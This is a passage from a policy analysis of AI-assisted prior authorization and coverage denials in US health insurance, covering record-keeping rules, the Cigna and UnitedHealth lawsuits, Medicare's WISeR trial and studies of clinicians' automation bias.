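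Reasons that gave the patient's walking distance, the state of her wound and the date of her last therapy session used to be fairly good evidence that somebody had read the file, because they were hard to write without reading it. A language model can now produce such a paragraph in seconds, for either outcome, which weakens that evidence. The full record above would be much weaker evidence if the software that recommended the denial had also written the paragraph about the stairs. Readers are at least unlikely to mistake the menu sentence in the short record for a physician's reasoning.

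The insurer can save the software's draft alongside the final text, so that an examiner can see which words the reviewer changed. It can also ask the reviewer to write two sentences of her own before she sees any draft. That would take a minute or two per denial, less if she dictates. The saved drafts are additional copies of health information, which the insurer has to protect and which a patient's lawyer may ask to see.

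Another check is to ask the reviewer about the case while she still remembers it. From January 2027, Iowa will allow something close to this. A provider whose prior authorization request has failed can ask for a consultation, which must happen within seven business days of the notice. But the law requires only that a suitably qualified reviewer take part, not the one who made the decision, so the patient's doctor could end up questioning a different reviewer who has read the same machine-written paragraph.

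### Logs that show an open page

An activity log lists which documents a reviewer opened and when. How long a note was open is no better proof that she read it than the total time she took to sign. Logs can also miss work done outside the system, such as when a nurse reads a passage aloud or the reviewer prints the file. If the facility faxed its notes as a single 60-page document, the log may show only that she opened the fax.

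Logs are better evidence that a review did not happen than that it did. If the medical director's reasons rely on a therapy note that she never opened, and she had no other way to see it, the examiner has found a serious problem. A log showing that she opened the note would support her account only slightly.

If reviewers gave a page number for each fact that decided the case, including at least one that wasn't in the software's summary, the examiner could check the substance of the review instead of guessing from how long it took. Finding the pages in a long fax might add a couple of minutes to a denial. An insurer could instead track scrolling, mouse movements or even eye movements, but that would be far more intrusive and still wouldn't show what the reviewer thought. Even a simple log records an employee's working day, so it makes sense to keep only the documents opened and their order,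 and to delete the log once the period for appeals and examinations is over.

### Decisions that nobody can rebuild

Suppose an examiner asks in November why the software recommended a denial in March. The vendor has updated the model twice since then, and the insurer has adopted new clinical criteria. If the insurer runs the case again, it learns only what the current software would recommend. Even an unchanged language model may not produce the same summary twice.

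Identifying the model behind a decision is even harder when the model keeps learning. NAIC Consumer Representatives' *Artificial Intelligence in Health Insurance* (2024), a report for consumer advocates who take part in NAIC's work but don't speak for it, describes a model that adjusts its criteria based on nurses' decisions. If nurses approve nearly all the requests it passes to them for a treatment, the model starts approving requests for that treatment itself. A version number that the vendor changes once a year wouldn't identify the model as it was when it assessed a particular patient.

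Draft standards from the National Committee for Quality Assurance (NCQA), a private organisation that accredits health plans, would require a plan to revalidate its AI after any change to the decision logic, the technology's features, the clinical guidelines or relevant policies (*Public Comment Overview*, 2025). Confirming that the output is still accurate and complete is a sensible safeguard for future patients, but it doesn't preserve the version that assessed the patient in March.

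The cheap remedy is to save the output exactly as the reviewer saw it, together with the inputs, the software version and the settings. This takes no clinician's time and shows what she had in front of her. Finding out whether the software would have recommended approval if its summary had included the patient's fall requires a working copy of the old version, which means paying the vendor to maintain and secure software it has retired. Saving the inputs also creates another set of medical records that could leak. An insurer might reasonably save the outputs for every denial, but keep working copies only for as long as patients can appeal and regulators can examine the cases.

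### What current rules require in the file

Starting in January 2027, Iowa will require a signed statement of reasons for denied or downgraded prior authorization requests. The statement must cite any coverage or clinical criteria the reviewer considered. The requesting provider must also receive a written attestation that the reviewer meets the state's requirements for specialty and for training or experience. The attestation lists the reviewer's board certifications, specialty expertise and education, but omits personally identifiable information.

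The attestation is evidence of who made the decision, not of how they made it. It is also the review organisation's own claim, and it doesn't name the reviewer, so the doctor can't look them up. The signature on the statement of reasons would presumably identify the reviewer anyway, so it is unclear what leaving out the name achieves. As the National Law Review points out, the attestation goes to the provider and not to the patient. Washington requires insurers to disclose the reviewer's credentials to both, though only for denials. Insurers there must also report the percentage of prior authorization denials made with the help of AI, so they will need some way to record whether AI was involved in each case.

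The 2024 wording of the Arizona Legislature's *20-2510. Health care insurers requirements; medical directors* required denials of prior authorization requests to be written, explained and signed by a medical director. Insurers had to keep copies and let the state's insurance department inspect them. The legislature dropped the signature requirement in 2025 through the Arizona House of Representatives' *HB 2054*, a bill mostly about lenders' licences and wildfire insurance. The change was a late amendment, according to the Arizona State Senate's *Fact Sheet for H.B. 2054*.

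Arizona's signature rule ended on September 26, 2025. ResourcePro's *Arizona Clarifies 2025 Health Insurance Denial Rules*, which summarises a bulletin from the state's insurance department, says that insurers must still explain each denial and keep internal records that identify the responsible medical director. The department may find a violation if an insurer doesn't document the director's identity or qualifications. The Arizona House of Representatives' *HB 2175* summary, which covers the 2025 independent-judgment act, still describes the signature as current law, so the old rule is easy to cite by mistake.

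Losing the signature matters little, since it showed only who took responsibility. The larger gap is that the independent-judgment rule came without a duty to keep evidence of that judgment. The Arizona Legislature's *20-3407. Denial of prior authorization; review of prior authorization*, which contains the rule for prior authorization, doesn't mention any record of the medical director's review. An examiner in Arizona may find only an explanation and a name.

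Private accreditation fills some of the gap, and states rely on it. In Arizona, an insurer can qualify to do utilization review through accreditation by NCQA or by URAC, another accrediting organisation. NCQA's *UM Accreditation 2026*, a proposed revision of its utilization management standards, allows only an appropriate clinical professional to deny care on medical grounds. The review must assess the patient's circumstances against the clinical criteria.

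Under NCQA's *UM Accreditation 2025 Proposed Standards Updates*, surveyors also read a random sample of up to 40 non-behavioral denial files to check whether the insurer sent its notices on time. An insurer needs at least 90% for the top score. For medical-necessity reviews, surveyors look only at denials. If a medical director rejects a recommended denial and approves the care, the case never enters the sample, so surveyors miss the decisions that would best show the director's independence.

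NCQA's *Overview of Proposed Updates to Health Plan Accreditation Standards* (June 2026) proposed stricter requirements for AI, including a factor under which a plan must be able to explain AI output in each case, with the criteria and sources behind it. NCQA would put this factor in its standard on the plan's written programme description, so surveyors might accept a policy as evidence without testing it on a case. The requirements would apply to surveys from July 1, 2027. For its broader AI standards, NCQA planned to give plans points in the first year just for submitting evidence and to start scoring the content in 2028.

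Griffin's (2026) presentation on URAC's programmes lists separate accreditations for utilization management and for independent review organisations. URAC also offers an AI accreditation with a track for organisations that use the technology, covering clinical oversight, patient awareness, privacy and monitoring for errors. These safeguards apply across an organisation, so an examiner would still need the individual file to learn what a reviewer did.

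### What advisers recommend

FTI Consulting recommends that plans hold "operational evidence" that human clinical review is meaningful, because policy statements alone won't satisfy regulators. It also suggests traceable decision logic and continuous monitoring. These recommendations have no legal force. They seem right but incomplete, because FTI doesn't specify what would count as evidence of a meaningful review. As a consultancy, FTI also has a commercial interest in recommending more oversight work.

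The NAIC Consumer Representatives recommend that reviewers have the authority and ability to overturn AI decisions, and that specialists regularly audit the tools on behalf of state regulators. A physicians' trade group interviewed for their report wanted people to be able to "trace a decision back to a specific actor". A record of the person's name and the software version would be enough to do that, but not to judge how the person and the software influenced each other.

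The remedies above (locked reasons, a first view, page references, saved drafts and outputs) also go beyond what the Iowa and Arizona statutes require.

### The case against detailed logging

A medical director could reasonably object that all this would make her job worse without improving her decisions. The typing would leave her less time to read. Once reviewers know that an auditor counts opened documents, they will open all of them. And an employer that can see how long each case takes will be tempted to use the figures to speed people up, which is the opposite of the log's purpose.

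NCQA has some sympathy with the complaint about paperwork. Its June 2026 proposals would cut back on "documentation-heavy evidence" such as screenshots, call logs and committee minutes, partly because plans nearly always score well on those items. The screenshots and call logs concern claims and member services, so the proposal to reduce them doesn't show how NCQA views records of clinical decisions. Case management is a closer parallel. There, NCQA would stop requiring staff to write a separate conclusion for each factor in an assessment but would still review the files.

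The objection is strong against minute-by-minute activity logs, which are intrusive, easy to game and hard to interpret, but much weaker against saved documents, criteria and recommendations, which a computer can store automatically. A fuller record mainly helps other people find bad denials, which they can't do from only a name, a time and a sentence chosen from a menu. It doesn't by itself make a denial more accurate.

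The advance note, in which a physician records an opinion before seeing the software's recommendation, does take time. An insurer could require it in a random tenth of cases. For a medical director with 30 doubtful cases a day, this would add about three minutes of daily work. The notes would provide no evidence about most individual patients, but she would write more than 600 of them in a year.

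## What investigations and lawsuits have revealed about review in practice

A single decision record rarely shows how a medical director reached her decision. Journalists, Senate investigators and patients' lawyers have sometimes obtained insurers' own time reports, training manuals and staff targets, which cover thousands of decisions. The best-known cases concern Cigna and UnitedHealth, two of the largest health insurers in the United States.

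Neither of the main lawsuits has reached trial, so much of what people repeat about them is still allegation. Court papers differ in what they establish. A complaint contains only one side's claims. The company must admit or deny each one, and whatever it admits is no longer in dispute. Employees' sworn statements are evidence, but they are untested until the other side questions the witness. A judge ruling on a motion to dismiss assumes the alleged facts are true and asks whether they would break the law. A discovery order decides only which documents and answers one side must give the other before trial.

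### Cigna: 300,000 denials in about 100 hours

Cigna's procedure-to-diagnosis process, known as PxDx, applies to claims for care the patient has already received. Software compares the billing code for a test or treatment with the diagnosis code on the same claim. If Cigna's coverage policy doesn't accept that diagnosis as a reason for that procedure, the claim goes to a medical director, who can sign off on a denial. PxDx is therefore closer to a fixed rule than a predictive model.

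ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported in March 2023 that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 requests for payment in this way in two months. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to documents ProPublica cited (summarised in InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*).

At that rate, 300,000 denials take 360,000 seconds, or 100 hours. One physician working full time could finish the two months' denials in two and a half weeks. At one minute per claim, the same work would have taken 5,000 hours, or about 16 physicians working full time for the two months.

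The 1.2-second average doesn't show how long anyone spent on a particular patient's claim. If physicians spent two minutes on one claim in every 100 and signed the other 99 in a batch without looking at them, the average would be the same. But if the figure is accurate, no more than about one claim in 100 can have had a two-minute review.

In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which Cigna and the patients suing it each set out their position, Cigna predicts that discovery will disprove the average review time of 1.2 seconds, but it gives no other figure. The true average would have to be 50 times as long to reach one minute.

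Cigna (2025) admits in its formal answer to the lawsuit that it has used PxDx to determine whether certain services were medically necessary and to make it easier to pay for common, low-cost ones. It denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". That denial would matter more under Iowa's law, which is limited to AI, than under California's.

Cigna's description of the review is more revealing than the dispute about how long it took. According to Cigna, a medical director could approve a denial after looking at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information submitted with the claim". Medical records are not on that list. Suppose a laboratory bills for a vitamin test that the policy covers only for patients with a bone disease. The patient has the disease, but the laboratory used the code for a routine check-up by mistake. A medical director who studied the claim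 for ten minutes would still deny it, because the patient's disease is recorded only in a chart she doesn't have.

Cigna also says in its defence that its medical directors would overturn a denial on appeal if they received information showing that the service was necessary. This suggests that the first reviewer may not have had that information.

Cigna's strongest point is that many of these denials may have been correct. It quotes ProPublica's article, which described PxDx as a cheap way to find claims that the company had a right to deny. A computer can apply a clear exclusion as well as a physician can, and more consistently. But an insurer that makes this argument is defending automatic denial, which is not what Cigna had told its members it was doing.

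### A medical director who "pushes the button"

Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023 (*Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*). They allege that Cigna promised that physicians would decide what was medically necessary, then had them rubber-stamp the software's denials in batches.

Judge Dale Drozd let part of the case continue in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (March 31, 2025). He dismissed the claim for the unpaid benefits themselves. Courthouse News reported that the patients had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to the money, and had relied instead on Cigna's coverage policy, which isn't a plan. He also dismissed three of the six patients for lack of standing, the legal right to bring a claim.

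The other three could proceed with a claim that Cigna breached its fiduciary duty under ERISA, which is to run an employer's plan according to its terms and in its members' interests. Two of them could also proceed under California's unfair competition law, relying on a state rule that they read as reserving medical-necessity decisions for licensed physicians.

Employers often give the insurer discretion to interpret a plan's terms, and a court then intervenes only if the insurer's reading is unreasonable. Drozd concluded that it would be unreasonable to read the plan in this case as allowing software to decide so long as "a medical director pushes the button". He wrote that this reading conflicts with the plan's plain language and is an abuse of discretion.

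Drozd was interpreting the terms of a private plan, not a statute. He made no finding on whether Cigna's doctors only pushed a button, because at this stage he had to take the patients' account as true. But the same question arises under the Illinois and Medicaid rules on who must make a denial, and a patient's lawyer can now cite a federal judge who thought that a signature alone was not a decision.

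The patients chose not to amend their complaint, so the case is now about how Cigna decided, not whether it should have paid. Their lawyers still have to persuade the court to certify a class by showing that many members' claims are similar enough to try together. They argue that Cigna applied one policy to everybody. Cigna replies that each service has its own coverage policy, that some members appealed and others didn't, and that some never had to pay the bill.

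By August 2026 Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026), which asked the court to extend several deadlines. Lawyers had deposed one company representative and taken seven other depositions of Cigna employees. The second company representative was due to testify from October 13 to 15. Under the proposed timetable, the patients would file their class-certification brief by October 29, 2026, Cigna would respond by January 11, 2027, and the patients would reply by March 15. A ruling on the class is therefore unlikely before spring 2027. The earlier schedule set the trial for November 30, 2027.

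A parallel case, *Snyder v. Cigna*, began in Connecticut in November 2023 and makes similar allegations under ERISA and state law. Law360's *Snyder et al v. Cigna Group et al* (2023) lists Cigna's request to dismiss it, again on the ground that it rests on a misleading article. The lawyers in the two cases have agreed to use the same search terms and to question each Cigna witness only once. *Snyder* gives a court a second chance to rule on the evidence, but it adds little evidence of its own because it draws on the same article and documents as the first lawsuit.

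### UnitedHealth: a predicted length of stay

The lawsuit against UnitedHealth concerns patients much like the 79-year-old woman with the broken hip. They were in Medicare Advantage plans, and the dispute is mostly about when the company stopped paying for their stays in skilled nursing facilities. A subsidiary, naviHealth, reviewed these stays using nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need to stay.

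The estate of Gene Lokken and other patients sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota in November 2023, alleging that it used nH Predict in place of physicians to end coverage. They also allege that managers told naviHealth staff to keep stays within 1% of the predicted length, and disciplined or dismissed those who didn't. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is about five hours, which leaves almost no room for judgment if the target applies to each patient. If it applies to the average of a whole caseload, an employee can let one patient stay a week longer, but other patients have to leave sooner.

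In its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) and the sworn statements filed with it, UnitedHealth Group denies that the tool decides anything. The company says that about 1,500 care coordinators, who are nurses and therapists, review continuing stays. They can approve more days, but if they can't establish that a stay is still necessary, they refer the case to one of about 122 medical directors, who alone can deny it. It also says the medical directors train for eight to twelve weeks and apply Medicare's criteria to each patient.

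On this account, nH Predict is a planning aid. It estimates how long the patient will stay, how much function she will regain and how much help she will need afterwards, and it shows where similar patients went after discharge. A coordinator can then arrange home care or order equipment in time.

But the company also says that the tool helps coordinators schedule their reviews. On the review date, a coordinator collects the patient's notes and either approves more days or refers the case. The coordinator has the final say on the schedule, but if the software predicts 14 days instead of 21, the question of ending coverage may come up a week earlier. The software can therefore affect how often patients face a possible denial without recommending one, even if the physician who decides is completely independent and never sees the prediction.

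Until May 2023, the link was closer for prior authorization. Allysia Druga, a naviHealth vice president, states under oath that from 2019 staff ran an nH Predict report whenever they referred a request to a medical director. She doesn't say whether the medical director read the report.

The company's lawyers go further than their witness. They write that medical directors decide "without relying on nH Predict" and have never relied on it to deny care in prior authorization, and they cite her statement for both points. She says that naviHealth doesn't use the tool to deny care, and that medical directors make the denials by applying Medicare's criteria. Her statement doesn't include the phrase about not relying on the tool or the word "never". The difference could be a matter of drafting. But the hardest fact to establish in the case is whether a physician who sees a prediction relies on it,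 and a vice president of operations could hardly know that about 122 physicians.

### What the Senate's figures add

In October 2024 the staff of the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *Refusal of Recovery*, a report on how three large Medicare Advantage insurers handled requests for care after a hospital stay. UnitedHealth's denial rate for prior authorization of this care rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022.

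UnitedHealth's denial rate more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019, according to the Minnesota court, which does not say that the tools caused the increase. People often describe the link as causal. For example, NFP, an insurance broker, tells employers that the Senate report found that AI-based claims software had contributed to a surge in denials.

The timing fits the patients' theory, but UnitedHealth brought in naviHealth's reviewers, training and procedures in the same month as the software, July 2019, so a rise in denials can't be attributed to the software alone. The year 2020 is also a poor baseline, because many insurers relaxed prior authorization early in the pandemic. And the figures are for admission to a facility, while the lawsuit is mainly about ending stays already under way.

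The figures would be much more useful if they separated requests that came to a medical director with an nH Predict report from those that came without one. naviHealth stopped running the reports in May 2023, so its own data might allow a rough before-and-after comparison. If the denial rate stayed the same, that would support UnitedHealth. If it fell sharply and nothing else had changed, it would be hard to argue that the reports had made no difference.

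### The discovery order of March 2026

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the patients' claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let those based on the insurance contract proceed. UnitedHealth's documents for members had said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. As in the Cigna case, the remaining dispute is about whether the insurer did what it promised.

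UnitedHealth then tried to limit initial discovery to whether the tool had replaced physicians, but the court refused. When the patients asked for more documents than the company would give, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins considered each request in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), dated March 9.

| Subject | What UnitedHealth must produce | What the court refused |
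|---|---|---|
| Policies and training | Procedures for nursing-facility claims since January 2017, and all documents that discuss or analyse nH Predict | Papers on rehabilitation hospitals and long-term acute care hospitals, where naviHealth doesn't use the tool |
| Design of nH Predict | How it works, its goals and expected benefits, whether the company meant it to supplant physicians' decisions, and who developed it | Source code, rules, data and the medical guidelines behind it |
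| Purchase of naviHealth | Papers on buying it to handle claims for care after hospital, and on projected savings | The value, revenue and profits of the companies |
| Investigations | Papers on government inquiries into nH Predict or AI in decisions on this kind of care | Internal inquiries into other algorithms or AI tools |
| Pay, performance and discipline | Records since November 2017 for care coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations on this care | Records for all other naviHealth employees |
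| AI Review Board | Its papers on nH Predict, and its members' names | Nothing |
| Notices ending coverage | Names and contact details of the staff involved for 300 patients, and names of everyone who trained staff in the tool | Names of all the staff involved, who number in the thousands |

In the order, Elkins decided what is relevant and did not find that UnitedHealth did anything wrong. Elkins expressly left for later whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

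Not having the code probably hurts the patients less than the attention source code gets in debates about AI would suggest. The code would show how nH Predict arrives at 14 days, but not what a coordinator or a physician did with the number. A staff training slide on how to handle a patient who stays longer than predicted is far better evidence of that. The refusal would matter more if the patients had to prove that the predictions were systematically too short. They would then need the underlying data, or at least a large set of predictions with each patient's outcome.

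The early start date also makes it possible to compare UnitedHealth's practices before and after it began using the tool, which no single decision record allows. UnitedHealth objected to handing over documents from before July 2019, when it didn't yet use the tool. Elkins replied that any change in denials, incentives or discipline once it did was directly relevant.

The records of the AI Review Board, an internal body that oversees the company's use of AI, could count for or against the company. Minutes showing that the board examined whether physicians were following predictions too closely would suggest that the company took that risk seriously. If the board discussed only accuracy and data security, the minutes would show the same gap as the testing in the NAIC survey, which covered the models but not the people using them.

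UnitedHealth had 21 days to comply. A later order, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026), moved the motion for class certification to December 31, 2026, and the end of fact discovery to March 11, 2027. The case should be ready for trial around December 6, 2027.

### Pay and discipline as evidence

The records on pay, performance and discipline bear more directly on reviewers' independence than anything else in the order. A physician who believes she'll miss a bonus or lose her job for departing from a prediction has a reason to follow it that is unrelated to the patient.

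Incentives are also easier to prove than states of mind, because managers write targets down and send them to many people, usually long before anyone sues. A target applies to every case a reviewer handles, so one document can be better evidence of general practice than a hundred individual files.

UnitedHealth argued that coordinators' targets were irrelevant because coordinators can't deny care. It offered the criteria it uses to evaluate medical directors, and documents to show that their pay doesn't depend on how many requests they approve or deny. If the documents bear this out, the directors' pay gives them no direct incentive to deny requests. But it could still reward speed, and the quickest way to review a file may be to agree with whatever is already in it.

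The argument about coordinators is weaker. A coordinator with a length-of-stay target has a reason to refer a patient to the medical director on the predicted day, when she might otherwise have approved another week. The director then sees more borderline cases, each of which a colleague has already declined to approve. Elkins ordered the company to produce the coordinators' records and called documents about them directly relevant.

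naviHealth's personnel files may contain little useful evidence. Julie Karger, a human resources director at UnitedHealth, states under oath that the files are in at least three databases, and that collecting them for the 2,300 current clinicians would take at least 2,300 hours. The files don't include managers' notes. A dismissal may appear only as a code for "voluntary" or "involuntary", so the file of a coordinator who lost her job for ignoring predictions could look the same as the file of one who was often late. The targets and the emails about them are likely to be better evidence.

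Proof that reviewers were under pressure wouldn't show that the pressure changed their decisions. Some physicians ignore targets, and others would have denied the same stays without them. If nobody was ever disciplined for disagreeing with the tool, staff may have been free to disagree, or they may have learned not to.

### UMR: denials without a reviewer

The US Department of Labor brought a simpler case in 2023 against UMR, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that administers self-insured employer plans. The department alleged that for about three years UMR had denied all claims for certain urine drug tests without anyone deciding whether the tests were medically necessary. It also alleged that UMR had denied emergency-room claims based on diagnosis codes alone. The two sides settled, so no trial tested these allegations.

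The case still shows that an investigator doesn't always need to know what a reviewer was thinking. If a system denies every claim of one kind, she can compare the claims with the outcomes and look for the step at which a person could have intervened. A physician's signature would have made the same process much harder to challenge, even if the physician changed nothing. The PxDx dispute is difficult because Cigna's process did include a person.

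The department also had an advantage over the patients in the other two cases because it supervises self-insured plans and can demand an administrator's records before filing a lawsuit. The Cigna patients began with a news article and waited almost two years for the ruling that let part of their case go ahead.

### Medicare's trial of AI-assisted review

Traditional Medicare, the government-run insurance for older and disabled people, had mostly avoided prior authorization. In January 2026 it began a trial called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model, or WISeR, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Under it, technology companies use AI to help review requests for 13 services that federal officials consider prone to fraud or misuse.

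CMS has said that licensed clinicians, not machines, make the final decision to refuse a request. Like the Illinois and Medicaid rules, this specifies who decides but not how much the software contributed. CMS also gives the companies an unusually open incentive to refuse care, by paying them a share of the spending their reviews avert, adjusted for quality. A clinician at such a company may have no personal target, but her employer earns more when she agrees with a recommendation to refuse care than when she overrules it.

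Most of the public evidence so far concerns delay. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma who has had quarterly injections for back pain for several years. In February he drove two and a half hours to his clinic and learned that he now needed approval first. He had to return about a month later, for a total of ten hours on the road. Other patients and doctors told Tahir that the Medicare trial was "horrendous" and full of red tape. Federal health officials respond that prior authorization can reduce fraud and contain costs.

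Both could be right, but neither point bears on whether the reviewers are independent. Curry's experience shows how a new approval step can harm a patient, and it would have been the same if a careful physician had read his whole file. An approval rate wouldn't show whether the reviewers are independent either. If the companies approved 90% of requests, their clinicians might be overruling the software often, or the software might be recommending approval nearly every time. To tell which, CMS would need the software's recommendation and the final decision for each request.

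### From one practice to many

These cases are good evidence that particular practices existed, because the insurers described those practices themselves. Cigna admits that it used PxDx to decide medical necessity, and describes a review based on codes and policies. UnitedHealth's witness says that staff ran nH Predict reports when they referred prior authorization requests to physicians.

It is much harder to say how common such practices are. These cases became public because somebody leaked documents or enough patients had reason to complain, and both are more likely at large insurers. An insurer that has never been in the news may have careful reviewers, or it may have a process like PxDx that nobody outside the company knows about, since a denial letter doesn't tell the patient how long the review took.

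Even a very large count of denials is limited evidence without something to compare it with. ProPublica's figure of 300,000 denials by Cigna over two months doesn't show what happened to Cigna's other claims in that period, how its physicians handle requests for approval before treatment, or what other insurers do.

The UnitedHealth case could come closer to measuring how often one company's physicians departed from the prediction. The court ordered the company to identify the staff involved in ending coverage for 300 patients, but didn't say how to choose the patients. If the choice is random and the plaintiffs' lawyers can establish how each decision was made, they could estimate the rate to within about six percentage points either way. They couldn't reliably estimate it from patients they picked themselves. UnitedHealth says it had already offered the records of a random sample of patients,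 and that the plaintiffs never replied.

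## Experiments and tests of whether reviewers decide independently

Company documents and testimony can show that a physician saw a prediction, but not what she would have decided if the prediction had been different. Experiments can show this, at least for groups of people. Researchers give similar professionals the same cases, change the recommendation for some of the professionals, and compare the answers.

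No published experiment appears to have tested whether insurers' own nurses or medical directors decide independently of the software. The nearest studies tested physicians making diagnoses and law students checking court files. A diagnosis usually has a right answer, while two careful physicians can disagree about whether a patient needs 14 more days in a nursing facility. The participants also didn't work for an employer that saved money when they agreed with the software. Their error rates are evidence of how professionals respond to wrong advice, but they can't be used to estimate how often insurers' reviewers make the same errors.

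### Physicians who received wrong advice

In the summer of 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six short written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Half of the physicians received recommendations without errors. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

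*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians given sound advice by a language model scored 84.9% on average for the quality of their diagnostic reasoning, while those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

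Those averages cover all six cases, so if the planted errors affected only the three cases that had them, the drop on those three was about twice as large. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show how many of the mistakes physicians would have made anyway. Its registration, *Trust or Verify*, lists 50 participants, so six people seem to be missing from the results.

An earlier study by Dratsch and colleagues found a much larger effect. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The suggestions were always right for the first ten images, which built up trust, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. When the suggestions were wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The review warns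 against applying these figures to ordinary practice because the product was simulated and its 30% error rate was high.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) recorded physicians' answers before they saw any advice. The 46 participants, all working in dermatology, answered 16 questions each. They then saw the software's answer with its cited sources and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, with physicians correcting 110 wrong answers and abandoning 23 right ones.

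In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and the software was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 31 of them. They did so in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the cited sources supported the software's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and the physicians judged the sources themselves, so someone the software had already persuaded might have been more inclined to see support.

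*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial of pathologists in which only 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%, met a strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI output. This seems to contradict the earlier findings, but the rate counts all observations, and the software displayed a wrong prediction in only 120 of them. If all 12 came from those 120, as the definition implies, the rate is 10% when the software was wrong. That is still far better than in the mammography study, and it may reflect better software, more careful readers or easier errors. An insurer can make almost any review process look safe in the same way, by reporting harm as a share of all its decisions.

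### People who checked a file

A medical director's work is more like checking a file against a list of requirements than diagnosing a patient from scratch. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of checking in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, using files from the Los Angeles courts. When a company sues over an unpaid debt and the defendant doesn't respond, court staff check the company's papers before a judge rules in its favour. They look for things such as proof of the last payment and of who owned the debt. The files average about 55 pages.

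The researchers gave 66 law students 80 minutes of training and then 12 files each. Some worked alone, and others had software that marked each requirement as satisfied or not, with quotations from the file that they could open and check.

Averaged across requirements, the students with software were right 5.3 percentage points more often, and they took about a quarter less time. In 18 evaluations the company had asked for more than its original claim allowed. Students with software caught 17 of these and students without it caught 11. But each group caught only half of the six failures to prove who had owned the debt.

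The students also caught most of the software's mistakes, although they accepted a few in files that unaided students got right. This is the best evidence that people can oversee a recommendation when they have the source documents and enough time. The students had up to ten minutes per file, compared with an average of four for the court's attorneys, and no target for how many files to approve.

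### What changes how much people rely on software

There is limited evidence that a reviewer should form her own view before she sees the recommendation. Every physician in the dermatology study answered before seeing the software's answer, and they still gave up a correct answer in about a third of the cases where the software was wrong. The study had no group that saw the software's answer first, so it can't show whether answering first helped. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues that tested AI both as a first and as a second opinion. Physicians did better with either than with conventional resources.

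Asking reviewers for their own view before they see the software's suggestion best preserves that view, but it may waste some good advice. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which early suggestions improved diagnoses, while suggestions that came after physicians had formed a hypothesis hardly helped. That is another reason, besides the time it takes, to ask for a first view in only a sample of cases. The sample is still worth having because it lets researchers compare the final answer with what the person and the software would each have achieved alone. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) builds its definition of reliance on knowing the person's own prediction for this reason.

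Explanations from AI can improve or worsen reviewers' decisions. Spitzer's team asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases. A control group had no help, and GPT-4 gave the others either a diagnosis alone, a list of five possible diagnoses, or step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the control group. When GPT-4's top diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw the list followed it in 63% to 80% of cases, while those who saw the reasoning followed it in about 30%.

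Despite this advantage, detailed reasoning made radiologists no better at resisting errors than no explanation did. Those who saw only a bare diagnosis followed wrong ones in 25% to 31% of cases. Some of the advantage may also come from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of the cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave a bare diagnosis. In an older randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* also describes, visual explanations did not remove the harm from biased recommendations.

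Worledge and colleagues distinguish explanations that describe the software's reasoning from explanations that let people check its evidence. They cite earlier work in which the second kind reduced over-reliance, and they designed their own tool to provide it. Quotations from a patient's file would help a medical director in the same way, but only to check the facts that the summary included.

In the mammography study, experience gave radiologists some protection, but even very experienced ones were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong outputs more often, and that people defer more when an output is harder to verify. These findings support laws such as Iowa's that require a reviewer from a similar specialty.

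Experts can also err by rejecting correct recommendations. Medical Economics reports that roughly three-quarters of the studies on "algorithm aversion" found that people overrode software even when they knew it was more accurate, and that the effect was strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians. A medical director who rejects a correct recommendation to approve care harms the patient, as does one who accepts a wrong recommendation to deny it.

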